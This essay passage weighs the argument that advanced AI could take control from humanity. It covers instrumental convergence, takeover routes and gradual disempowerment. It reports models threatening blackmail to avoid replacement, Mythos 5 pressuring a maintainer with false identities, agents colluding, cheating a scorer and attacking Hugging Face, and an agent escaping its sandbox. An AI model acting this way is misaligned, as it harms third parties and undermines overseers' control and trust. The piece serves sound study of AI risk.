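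We outnumber gorillas, but like them we are large and easy to find, and we breed almost as slowly. Our failure to control bacteria is therefore little reason to think that something more capable than us would fail to control us.

### Why culture may strengthen the argument

Commenters on LessWrong mostly reject the objection that building a more intelligent machine is not so dangerous if humans owe their position to culture. They argue that AI systems may be much better than people at the things that make culture work. A language model learns from more text than anyone could read. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and most of the skill is lost when the person dies, but a trained AI can be copied in minutes. A system trained in every field might also immediately connect a result in one field to a question it answers in another, which might take people decades.

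Experiments on people suggest these advantages matter. Researchers have asked chains of participants to improve paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes and pass them on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such studies, finds that improvements build up more readily when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Participants do not need to understand why an improvement works, as long as they copy the successful versions. AI systems can copy almost perfectly, and the number that can run at once depends on hardware rather than births.

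But perfect copying can also be a weakness, because a thousand identical systems may all make the same mistake. The models that Boyd and colleagues describe show why copying has to be combined with new discoveries. Partly connected groups probably do well because their members try different things before they compare results. Developers would have to preserve some of that variety among AIs, or the AIs would have to create it themselves.

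Gorillas could not read human books or use human tools, so they gained nothing from human knowledge. People, by contrast, can use what AIs discover, at least while they can understand it or get another AI to apply it, and both sides may then draw on the same stock of knowledge. This difference matters more under the cultural explanation, but the protection it gives people weakens if AIs keep their discoveries to themselves or make them faster than people can absorb them.

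### An isolated AI and a crowd of AIs

The three explanations lead to different expectations about which AI systems could threaten human control. The table assumes that the systems would use their abilities against people.

| If humans owe their position mainly to | A brilliant AI, cut off from others | Many moderately able AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reasoning | Dangerous, because it can work out what it needs | Less dangerous, because many ordinary reasoners may never match a brilliant one |
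| Cumulative culture | Weak wherever it lacks inherited knowledge | Dangerous over time, if they keep and improve what each of them learns |
| Large-scale cooperation | Weak unless it can recruit people or other AIs | Dangerous if they work together, much less so if they are rivals |

An isolated AI would be like Franklin's crew, but today's systems learn from human writing, so even a model that never contacts another machine has learned a large part of human culture. How much this helps depends on the problem. Franklin's ships had a library, but its books evidently did not teach his men to live as the Netsilik did. Human writing is also a poor guide to problems nobody has solved and to skills people teach by demonstration. But it covers law, finance, computer security and persuasion in great detail, and a system seeking power over people would need to know these subjects.

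The strongest case for worrying about a crowd of ordinary AIs comes from Richerson and Boyd's *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020). They argue that a whole population of fairly weak individual intelligences can, over generations, produce better solutions than any single genius. Copying would not produce this result in every population of AIs. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a theoretical study from July 2026, finds that social learning reliably takes hold only among agents of intermediate ability, because agents that know too little have nothing worth copying and those that know a great deal hardly need to copy. Ability here is relative to the difficulty of the environment, so systems that need no help with routine work might still learn a lot from one another on harder problems.

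If humans gained control over other species through culture or cooperation, testing one AI alone could badly underestimate what many AIs could do together. Similarly, giving reasoning puzzles to one of Franklin's officers and a Netsilik hunter would have revealed very little about which of them would survive the winter.

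## What the argument must assume about AI goals

The second-species argument needs a premise about what AI systems would want, because we can't infer from their abilities alone how they would use them. The gorilla story doesn't supply this premise, since it leaves out what humans wanted. The less the argument has to assume about AI goals, the stronger it is.

### Four possible assumptions

There are four main candidates, and they support different conclusions.

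| Assumption about AI systems | Conclusion it supports | What still needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility: they want to harm or dominate people | Takeover, followed by extinction or subjection | Where such a wish would come from |
| Competition: they want resources that people also need | People lose land, energy or income, and perhaps their lives | Why the AIs would not trade or accept limits |
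| Indifference: they pursue some aim and give little weight to what people want | Takeover, if people are in the way and the AIs can overcome them | How people would fare afterwards |
| No goals: people come to depend on them | Disempowerment without takeover | Why people could not take their decisions back |

The argument doesn't require AIs to be hostile to humans. If it assumes that they compete with humans for resources, it must also assume that they are indifferent to human losses. Two parties who want the same land can share it, buy it or go to court. Competition leads to dispossession when one side cares little about the other's loss and can get away with ignoring it. Indifference can lead to conflict without competition, because people might obstruct an AI that wanted none of their resources by switching it off or changing its instructions.

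A thermostat is indifferent to people but poses no threat, so indifference alone is not enough to lead to takeover. The argument must assume at least that human control gets in the way of some aim the AI has, and that the AI gives human control less weight than that aim. Such an AI could still care about people to some extent. Humans could also lose control by becoming dependent on AI, which requires even weaker assumptions about its goals but doesn't involve anyone taking control from humans.

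### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Chess programs are a small-scale example. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a program gives each position, the program will use the same skill to try to lose.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out what is right and not care, so intelligence alone would not guarantee that it did what is right. Some philosophers think that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it. Even if they are right, a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without that understanding.

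But the orthogonality thesis also allows a superintelligence that wants only to help people. Pinker, the psychologist who credits human success to individual reasoning, starts from much the same premise as Bostrom and reaches the opposite conclusion. Since goals are separate from intelligence, he sees no reason why a clever machine would want to conquer anyone. The thesis removes one reason for feeling safe, but an argument for danger needs a further premise.

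### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to fill this gap. He argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

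Suppose a robot fetching coffee assigns a value of 1 to success and cares about nothing else, and someone will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*. If the robot can disable the switch without reducing its chance of success, doing so has an expected value of 1, so it will disable the switch however small *p* is. Now suppose it also assigns a value of −*c* to interfering with people. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot will do it only if *p* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, it will leave the switch alone. The conclusion that the robot will disable the switch even when *p* is very small therefore depends on it caring about almost nothing except fetching the coffee.

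Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's wording combines two claims, that power would help agents with many different goals and that such agents will pursue it. More money would help Thorstad, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Misalignment alone doesn't establish this, since even an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

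The meaning of "a wide range of goals" is also unclear. In the discussions Ngo collected in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel accepts for the sake of argument that agents with most possible goals would gather resources without limit, but argues that this does not constrain what people build. Most possible car designs lack a working steering wheel, but car makers don't choose designs at random. Buck Shlegeris, who had defended the argument from convergence in the same discussion, said that Garfinkel and others had changed his mind.

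Matthew Graves suggested a better comparison for defenders of the thesis. Aerodynamics limits which planes stay in the air, even though it doesn't limit which ones people can build. Similarly, if gathering resources and staying in operation help an agent perform better, developers who select agents for performance may unintentionally select for these behaviors. Ngo replied, as he usually does, that this depends on what the training rewards.

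Garfinkel is right that we learn little about the goals of actual AIs by counting possible goals. But his comparison with cars is too comforting in one respect, because a car maker can turn the steering wheel and see what happens, while developers have no equally simple way to check an AI's goals. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) sets out many possible answers to what goals AIs will have, partly to convey how uncertain the answer is.

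### Modest goals and powerless victims

Many versions of the argument assume that AIs will have long-term goals. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, begins with this claim. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* explains why the assumption matters. If a robot has five minutes to fetch the coffee and can't take over the world in that time, taking over the world won't help it.

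Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the second-species argument does not require AIs to have long-term or insatiable goals. His examples are European colonisers and factory farming, in which the powerful put a small gain for themselves above the interests of the powerless. A settler who wanted a farm for his family could get one within a few years, and people who buy cheap chicken want dinner. Neither has to want to rule anyone, but the settler's farm took land from other people, and the demand for cheap chicken keeps billions of birds in crowded sheds. A small gain is enough to motivate such harm when the powerful give almost no weight to the victims' interests and the victims cannot resist.

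The farming example also shows how short-lived desires can sustain long-term control. Each shopper's desire ends with the meal, but there are always more shoppers, so chickens never regain their freedom. Similarly, a steady supply of AIs working on short tasks might keep people out of power even if no AI plans beyond its own task.

In both examples, however, the stronger side already had an overwhelming advantage over its victims, or could gain one through sacrifices it was willing to make. Chickens pose almost no risk to farmers. An AI with a modest goal would have much less reason to start an uncertain struggle against people who could still cut off its electricity. Kokotajlo's argument is convincing about how such AIs might treat people once they were far more powerful than humans, but less convincing about why they would seek that power.

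Kokotajlo addresses this second question with a story about a self-driving car that wants only to reach Reno quickly while obeying the law and keeping its passengers safe. The car reasons that it may be in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation could shorten the road. At a traffic light, it puts a copy of itself on an unsecured server, where the copy is to take over as much computing power as it can and bargain with the simulator. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, objected that the car's goal is not really modest, because the car will pursue any improvement, however unlikely. Kokotajlo answered that people already design cars to reduce the risk of accidents by tiny fractions of a per cent.

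Tallinn has the stronger argument here. A car satisfied with a reasonably quick route would have no reason to break into the server, and a car that cared about the law in general would not do it. Kokotajlo himself described his arguments about limited goals as shaky.

### Is the wish to dominate an evolved trait?

Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are attributing a human failing to machines. Natural selection made humans competitive, but engineers who want a machine to solve problems have no reason to add that trait. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, likewise argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019) that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They said our ancestors had both because both helped them survive and reproduce, but AI systems have no such history. 80,000 Hours lists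 a related objection: if capable agents tend to seek power, why aren't all capable humans dangerously power-seeking?

These are good reasons to reject the assumption of hostility, but they don't count against indifference. Russell used the coffee robot against LeCun in a public exchange about the article, because the robot disables its off switch without any hatred or love of power. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards. Like Garfinkel's reply, his is about what people will choose to build. In the calculation above, LeCun expects developers to make *c* large, and his reply fails if they try and don't succeed.

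AI systems might also acquire human drives without evolving them, by learning from what humans have written. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that a system with superhuman abilities would be a serious danger even if its instinct for self-preservation were no stronger than an ordinary person's. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the work, agrees with LeCun that intelligence can exist without such drives. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not pursue goals. He objects that the leading companies are building agents instead.

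### How recent models have behaved

Experiments can now test some of these expectations. In June 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which 16 models from several developers worked as assistants in invented companies. Some models, after reading in company emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The experiment therefore shows that some models would harm a person to stay in operation, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

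A less contrived case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model access to the real internet and was running it without its usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst episode, it tried to get harmful code into an unrelated software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

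During the episode, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In AISI's October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model would have stopped if it had been clear that these people were real. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses and no internet connection.

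Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of added information. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

This weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for optimism. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that models with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. Mythos 5 could also give the right answer when asked, but did not act on it during the task.

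Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 types of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. The researchers suspect that the motive was to complete the task, though they admit their evidence is indirect. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic likewise blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task", and neither account mentions any wish to hurt people.

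AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figure was 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both newer Claude models. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

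The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often and may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's score has a different problem, because the model usually stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated and might have acted differently on the real internet.

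Severe episodes also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's own tests and training. The search found four cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during cybersecurity tests, and nothing else as serious. It did not cover AISI's tests.

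### From a single task to a lasting goal

Mythos 5's conduct fits the assumption of indifference on a small scale. The model used a stranger's project to pursue its aim and did not give the stranger's interests enough weight to stop. It also deceived people to achieve that aim, much as instrumental convergence would predict. But the testers gave it the aim, which lasted only as long as the exercise. The study shows no sign that the model wanted influence for any later purpose, or that it carried an aim from one run to the next.

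If a model's behaviour served the same end across unrelated tasks, such as weakening human oversight, that would be evidence of a lasting goal. UK AISI has looked for something like this by giving models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. Two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never did so spontaneously, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

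AIs may not need lasting goals of their own if people give them long enough tasks. An agent that has to run a business for ten years has a ten-year goal, so Carlsmith's point about the five-minute coffee errand doesn't apply to it. If it treated obstacles as Mythos 5 did, it might try to gain influence over regulators, suppliers and anyone able to close the business. But it would have to hide this from its owners for years, and they would have many chances to correct or replace it. Mythos 5 tried to deceive only one maintainer during one exercise, and it failed.

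## How greater capability could turn into control

An AI system that acts against human wishes still has to overcome the people who resist it. Ngo's fourth premise in *AGI safety from first principles* is that highly intelligent, misaligned agents would gain control of humanity's future. He notes that his other premises do not imply this, because it also depends on technology, economics and politics.

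### One modern person in the Stone Age

Ngo's counterexample is a modern person who goes back to the Stone Age with only present-day knowledge. Science has made people far more capable than their distant ancestors, but Ngo very much doubts that this visitor could take over the world. The visitor can be in only one place, can't send messages quickly and might die in an accident. There is also hardly any infrastructure, so even someone who knows how a rifle works couldn't make one without steel, tools and powder.

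An AGI would not have many of these limits because it is software and easy to copy. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies of itself. A better comparison might then be a town of modern people who can talk to one another instantly. However, humans would own the power supply that the copies depend on.

Ngo thinks greater intelligence brings power, through large-scale coordination and new technology. If misaligned AGIs were together much better at both than all humans and aligned AGIs combined, he expects they would gather more resources, unless something constrained them or they coordinated badly. But taking over the world is very hard, and powerful people usually fight back when they see their position weakening.

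Ngo is right to count aligned machines on the human side. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace lists the assumption that superhuman AI would outcompete humans as one of the gaps in the usual argument. An AI agent would have to outcompete people who have powerful software of their own, which is harder than outcompeting people without it.

### A decisive technological lead

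Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a single AGI that gains power mainly through technological breakthroughs, largely apart from the wider economy. It needs to be much better at research than anyone else and to keep that lead long enough to use it. It then invents something nobody can defend against. Writers have suggested nanotechnology, biotechnology and hacking, but Ngo notes that it is difficult to give a detailed account because the technologies don't exist yet. He still thinks it very likely that some future technology would give its sole possessor a decisive strategic advantage.

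Whether one system could be the only one to have it depends on how quickly AI improves. Ngo asks whether raising an AGI's intelligence by some amount δ would raise the intelligence of the best successor it can build by more than δ or by less. As a simplification, suppose we can measure intelligence in points. Suppose also that the first AGI builds a successor 10 points better than itself, and that each extra point in the designer adds *r* points to its best successor. The gains in successive generations are then 10, 10*r*, 10*r*² and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the gains shrink and never total more than 20 points, but if *r* is 1.5, they grow and total more than 1,100 points after ten generations.

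Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that the gains would not shrink. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each improvement. Humans also could not use their discoveries to build themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. Ngo finds this a strong argument that progress will eventually become much faster, but he is less sure when. The process might make little difference until AGIs are already superintelligent.

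He also gives three reasons to doubt that one system would suddenly jump ahead. Many researchers are competing to build general abilities into AI, so they are unlikely to leave easy improvements for one project to find. The supply of computing power grows fairly steadily. Most technologies have improved continuously, as chess programs did over several decades. Progress could still keep accelerating, but if several projects accelerate together, none may get far enough ahead.

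A technological lead can also fail to produce control. The new technology may need factories or long experiments, which others could notice and stop. Its owner may be unable or unwilling to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first and never used them to force the Soviet Union to submit. An AI might be less reluctant, but it would still have to turn an invention into enough force before its rivals caught up.

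### Influence gained inside the economy

Paul Christiano describes a slower process in which many AI systems gain influence because people give them work. The systems run more and more companies and institutions, and people correct the small failures they notice. Eventually society depends on these systems so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them stop serving people at about the same time. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might trigger this failure. After that, the systems no longer have a reason to obey human laws.

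The systems need not have planned this together. Each might have followed the rules to avoid being replaced, and this reason disappears for all of them once nobody can replace them. Ngo compares this to large corporations gaining power even though most people disapprove of their goals. But corporations' human staff put some pressure on them to respect human values, and groups of AGIs would not face this pressure.

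In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply reverse the process. He imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to take it back. He noted that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would not want the change reversed. This route may therefore end in force even though it begins with ordinary business, and if armies are automated too, people who object will have no human soldiers to fight for them.

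Christiano's scenario requires the AIs to have goals that conflict with human control and to fail at the same time. If different developers train systems with different faults, some may keep working when others fail, and people could use the working ones to restore order. Societies could also keep manual backups, as hospitals keep generators. But backups cost money every year and bring no benefit until something fails, so companies under competitive pressure have a reason to stop maintaining them.

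### Handing over decisions

People might also lose control by giving it away to systems that decide better than they do. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out this possibility in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give most decisions to AI systems.
3. AI systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations.
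4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

The fourth step is the weakest. AI Impacts itself objects that people don't usually become disempowered by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. Control depends on who sets the aims and can change them, even if the software makes more of the decisions. A driver using a navigation app, for example, still chooses the destination and can ignore the app, although it chooses every turn.

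People will find it harder to keep power over AI systems if they can't judge the systems' decisions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult allies and can't tell from interviews or references which applicants are loyal. He can legally fire the manager he hires, but he may never learn that he should.

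In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

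Consumers can buy coffee, for example, because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century. If AI systems replace most workers, that money will go elsewhere by default, and companies will have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments have also needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either.

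The argument about culture is similar. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. A belief that AI systems create and spread would not need healthy human communities to survive. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts became training data, and other companies' models later needed only a few lines of prompting to behave like Sydney.

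People might notice one of these changes and use another part of society to resist it, for example by electing a government that taxes AI companies and supports displaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. Their paper distinguishes two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people even for basic necessities, as Moravec thought robot companies would in a completely free market.

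This argument needs much weaker assumptions about AI goals than Christiano's, and Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers is not enough to prevent disempowerment. But it needs strong assumptions about human institutions. Governments that live on oil revenue provide a partial test, since they also depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are autocratic, which fits the theory, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it has lost only part of what Kulveit and colleagues think keeps governments responsive.

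*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, unrest or a fall in spending, any of which might slow investment in AI or bring a government hostile to AI to power. Such disruption doesn't clearly favour human control, because it might also make leaders more dependent on AI. But it does make a steady loss of power less likely than a series of crises in which people have some chance to act.

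### Speed, transparency, deployment and coordination

Ngo names four factors that would affect whether people could stay in control of AGIs that were not fully aligned.

The speed of development determines how long people have to react. Ngo calls the time between human-level AI and superintelligence the takeoff period. AlphaGo and similar game-playing programs took a long time to develop but then went quickly from top amateur to superhuman level, which is some evidence that this period will be short. But games favour fast progress because a program can play millions of them against itself and learn immediately who won each one.

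Transparency is people's ability to understand and predict what a system will do. If they could see that it was planning to betray them, they could shut it down first. Ngo discusses three ways to make systems more transparent. Researchers can examine a network's internal workings, reward it for explaining itself, or choose designs that are easier to interpret, though he strongly suspects that such designs would not be competitive. If a weaker AI tries to deceive its supervisors and fails, developers also get a warning about its successors. But a system might realise at the same moment that it could betray people and that it would not yet succeed, in which case there may be no warning until a system expects to succeed.

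How developers deploy an AGI affects what it can reach. They could run it on secure hardware and allow it only approved actions, such as answering questions. This would restore some of the limits on the Stone Age visitor. Ngo thought this approach seemed safer but was unlikely in a competitive market, where he expected almost everyone to have an AGI assistant on their phone.

Ngo was also pessimistic about human coordination, because countries had failed to prevent global warming even though it is gradual and well documented. He thought it would be much easier to agree on limits if AI passed human ability over decades instead of weeks, especially if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. He expected agreement to be harder if many companies and governments were involved. But having more competing projects also makes it less likely that one AI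 will gain a decisive lead.

One reader of Ngo's chapter asked why anyone should expect a contest between "us" and the AIs. The reader thought humans would very likely recruit AGIs as allies against other humans, and remove safeguards or hand over resources in order to win.

### Small groups that conquered large regions

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* offers some historical evidence about how such alliances can turn out. It discusses three sixteenth-century commanders who took large regions with small forces. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered much of the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque established Portuguese power around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo wrote it in response to the view that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. He admits he is not a historian and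 that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

In the discussions that Ngo collected, the researcher Max Daniel and Jaan Tallinn raised organised resistance, luck and disease as reasons for doubt. Luck matters because three famous successes are weak evidence unless we also count the many expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived.

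Disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out and before he returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's conquest, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo fairly replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso is the weakest example of taking over a region. He mainly seized ports and fortresses, such as Goa and Malacca, and used them to dominate sea trade. He failed to take Aden and did not conquer a large inland empire.

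The surviving Spanish accounts should also be read with caution because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, they present an exploitative conquest as a just war. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the traditional picture of a handful of adventurers defeating an empire. Cortés had many thousands of native allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and they greatly outnumbered his own men in the final siege. Restall also argues that the conquest remained incomplete for much longer than the Spanish claimed. An independent Inca state, for example, survived until 1572. Other historians, including Camilla Townsend, give more weight to Spanish technology, such as steel weapons and ships.

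Cortés's reliance on local allies supports Kokotajlo's main point. Cortés could take control without being stronger than everyone in Mexico, as long as he was strong enough to be useful to one side and was in charge when the war ended. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to fight the Aztecs and received privileges for their help, but they also ended up under Spanish rule. People who recruit AGIs against human rivals could likewise end up under the AGIs' control.

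But the conquests are poor evidence that superior *intelligence* leads to control, since nobody has good reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The conquerors had ships, weapons and experience of other wars, and could get reinforcements from overseas. An AI could gain some of these advantages through intelligence, but it would have to get others from people.

One proposal for testing the effect of skill more directly used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players with roughly equal forces try to conquer Europe. Players negotiate in private and can break their promises. If a much more skilful player regularly took control of the board, this would suggest that persuasion and planning can lead to dominance without an advantage in technology or numbers. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

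Ngo objected to the proposal, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. Everyone in Diplomacy is trying to conquer the map, and the rules guarantee that each player can negotiate with the others on equal terms. Real governments have police and laws, mostly aren't trying to conquer one another, and can refuse to let an AI have an army. A good player's success might therefore overstate how easily skill leads to control. But it might also understate how easily this happens, because players can't invent new weapons.

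### Agents that cooperated without permission

An incident in July 2026 provides some direct evidence about whether AI agents can coordinate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

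The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to get the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They put most of their effort into trying to get past the expected check, which OpenAI had not included.

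Their cooperation was still impressive. One agent coordinated the work by sending hundreds of assignments to others, who often divided them further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes conflicted, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period.

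Of the 533 agents already active when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their "peers". This makes it easier to believe that many AI systems could act together against human wishes without anyone telling them to. But these agents had unusually similar interests, since they were taking the same test and worried about the same scorer. Most of them also ran on the same model. Greenblatt's summary (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't infer that AIs from rival companies, working for rival owners, would cooperate as readily.

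The agents also did not gain lasting control of anything. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of their runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once. The agents still relied on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. They mostly tried to deceive the scoring program and rarely tried to deceive people. Even so, OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

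The investigation had serious limits. It did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, and that model had taken part in the attack. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued against calling the report independent. The basic account of what the agents did is still well supported by their own messages, but the report can't establish how common such behaviour is.

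In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. She fears that later agents could maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit more capable models as the company builds them, and gradually gain control of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. This scenario combines features of all three routes, because the agents would use a technological lead, gain influence inside an organisation and benefit from decisions people had handed over.

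Cotra's percentage is an impression and is hard to interpret as a measurement. The agents had operated at scale, cooperated and shown they were willing to break rules, but Cotra concedes that they were not trying hard to hide from people or plan for the long term. To take over, agents would need to do both, and they would need enough control over hardware to survive an attempt to shut them off.

### OpenAI's pauses

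OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks in August. It also announced monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff would have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In another failure, on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards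 after security incident* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

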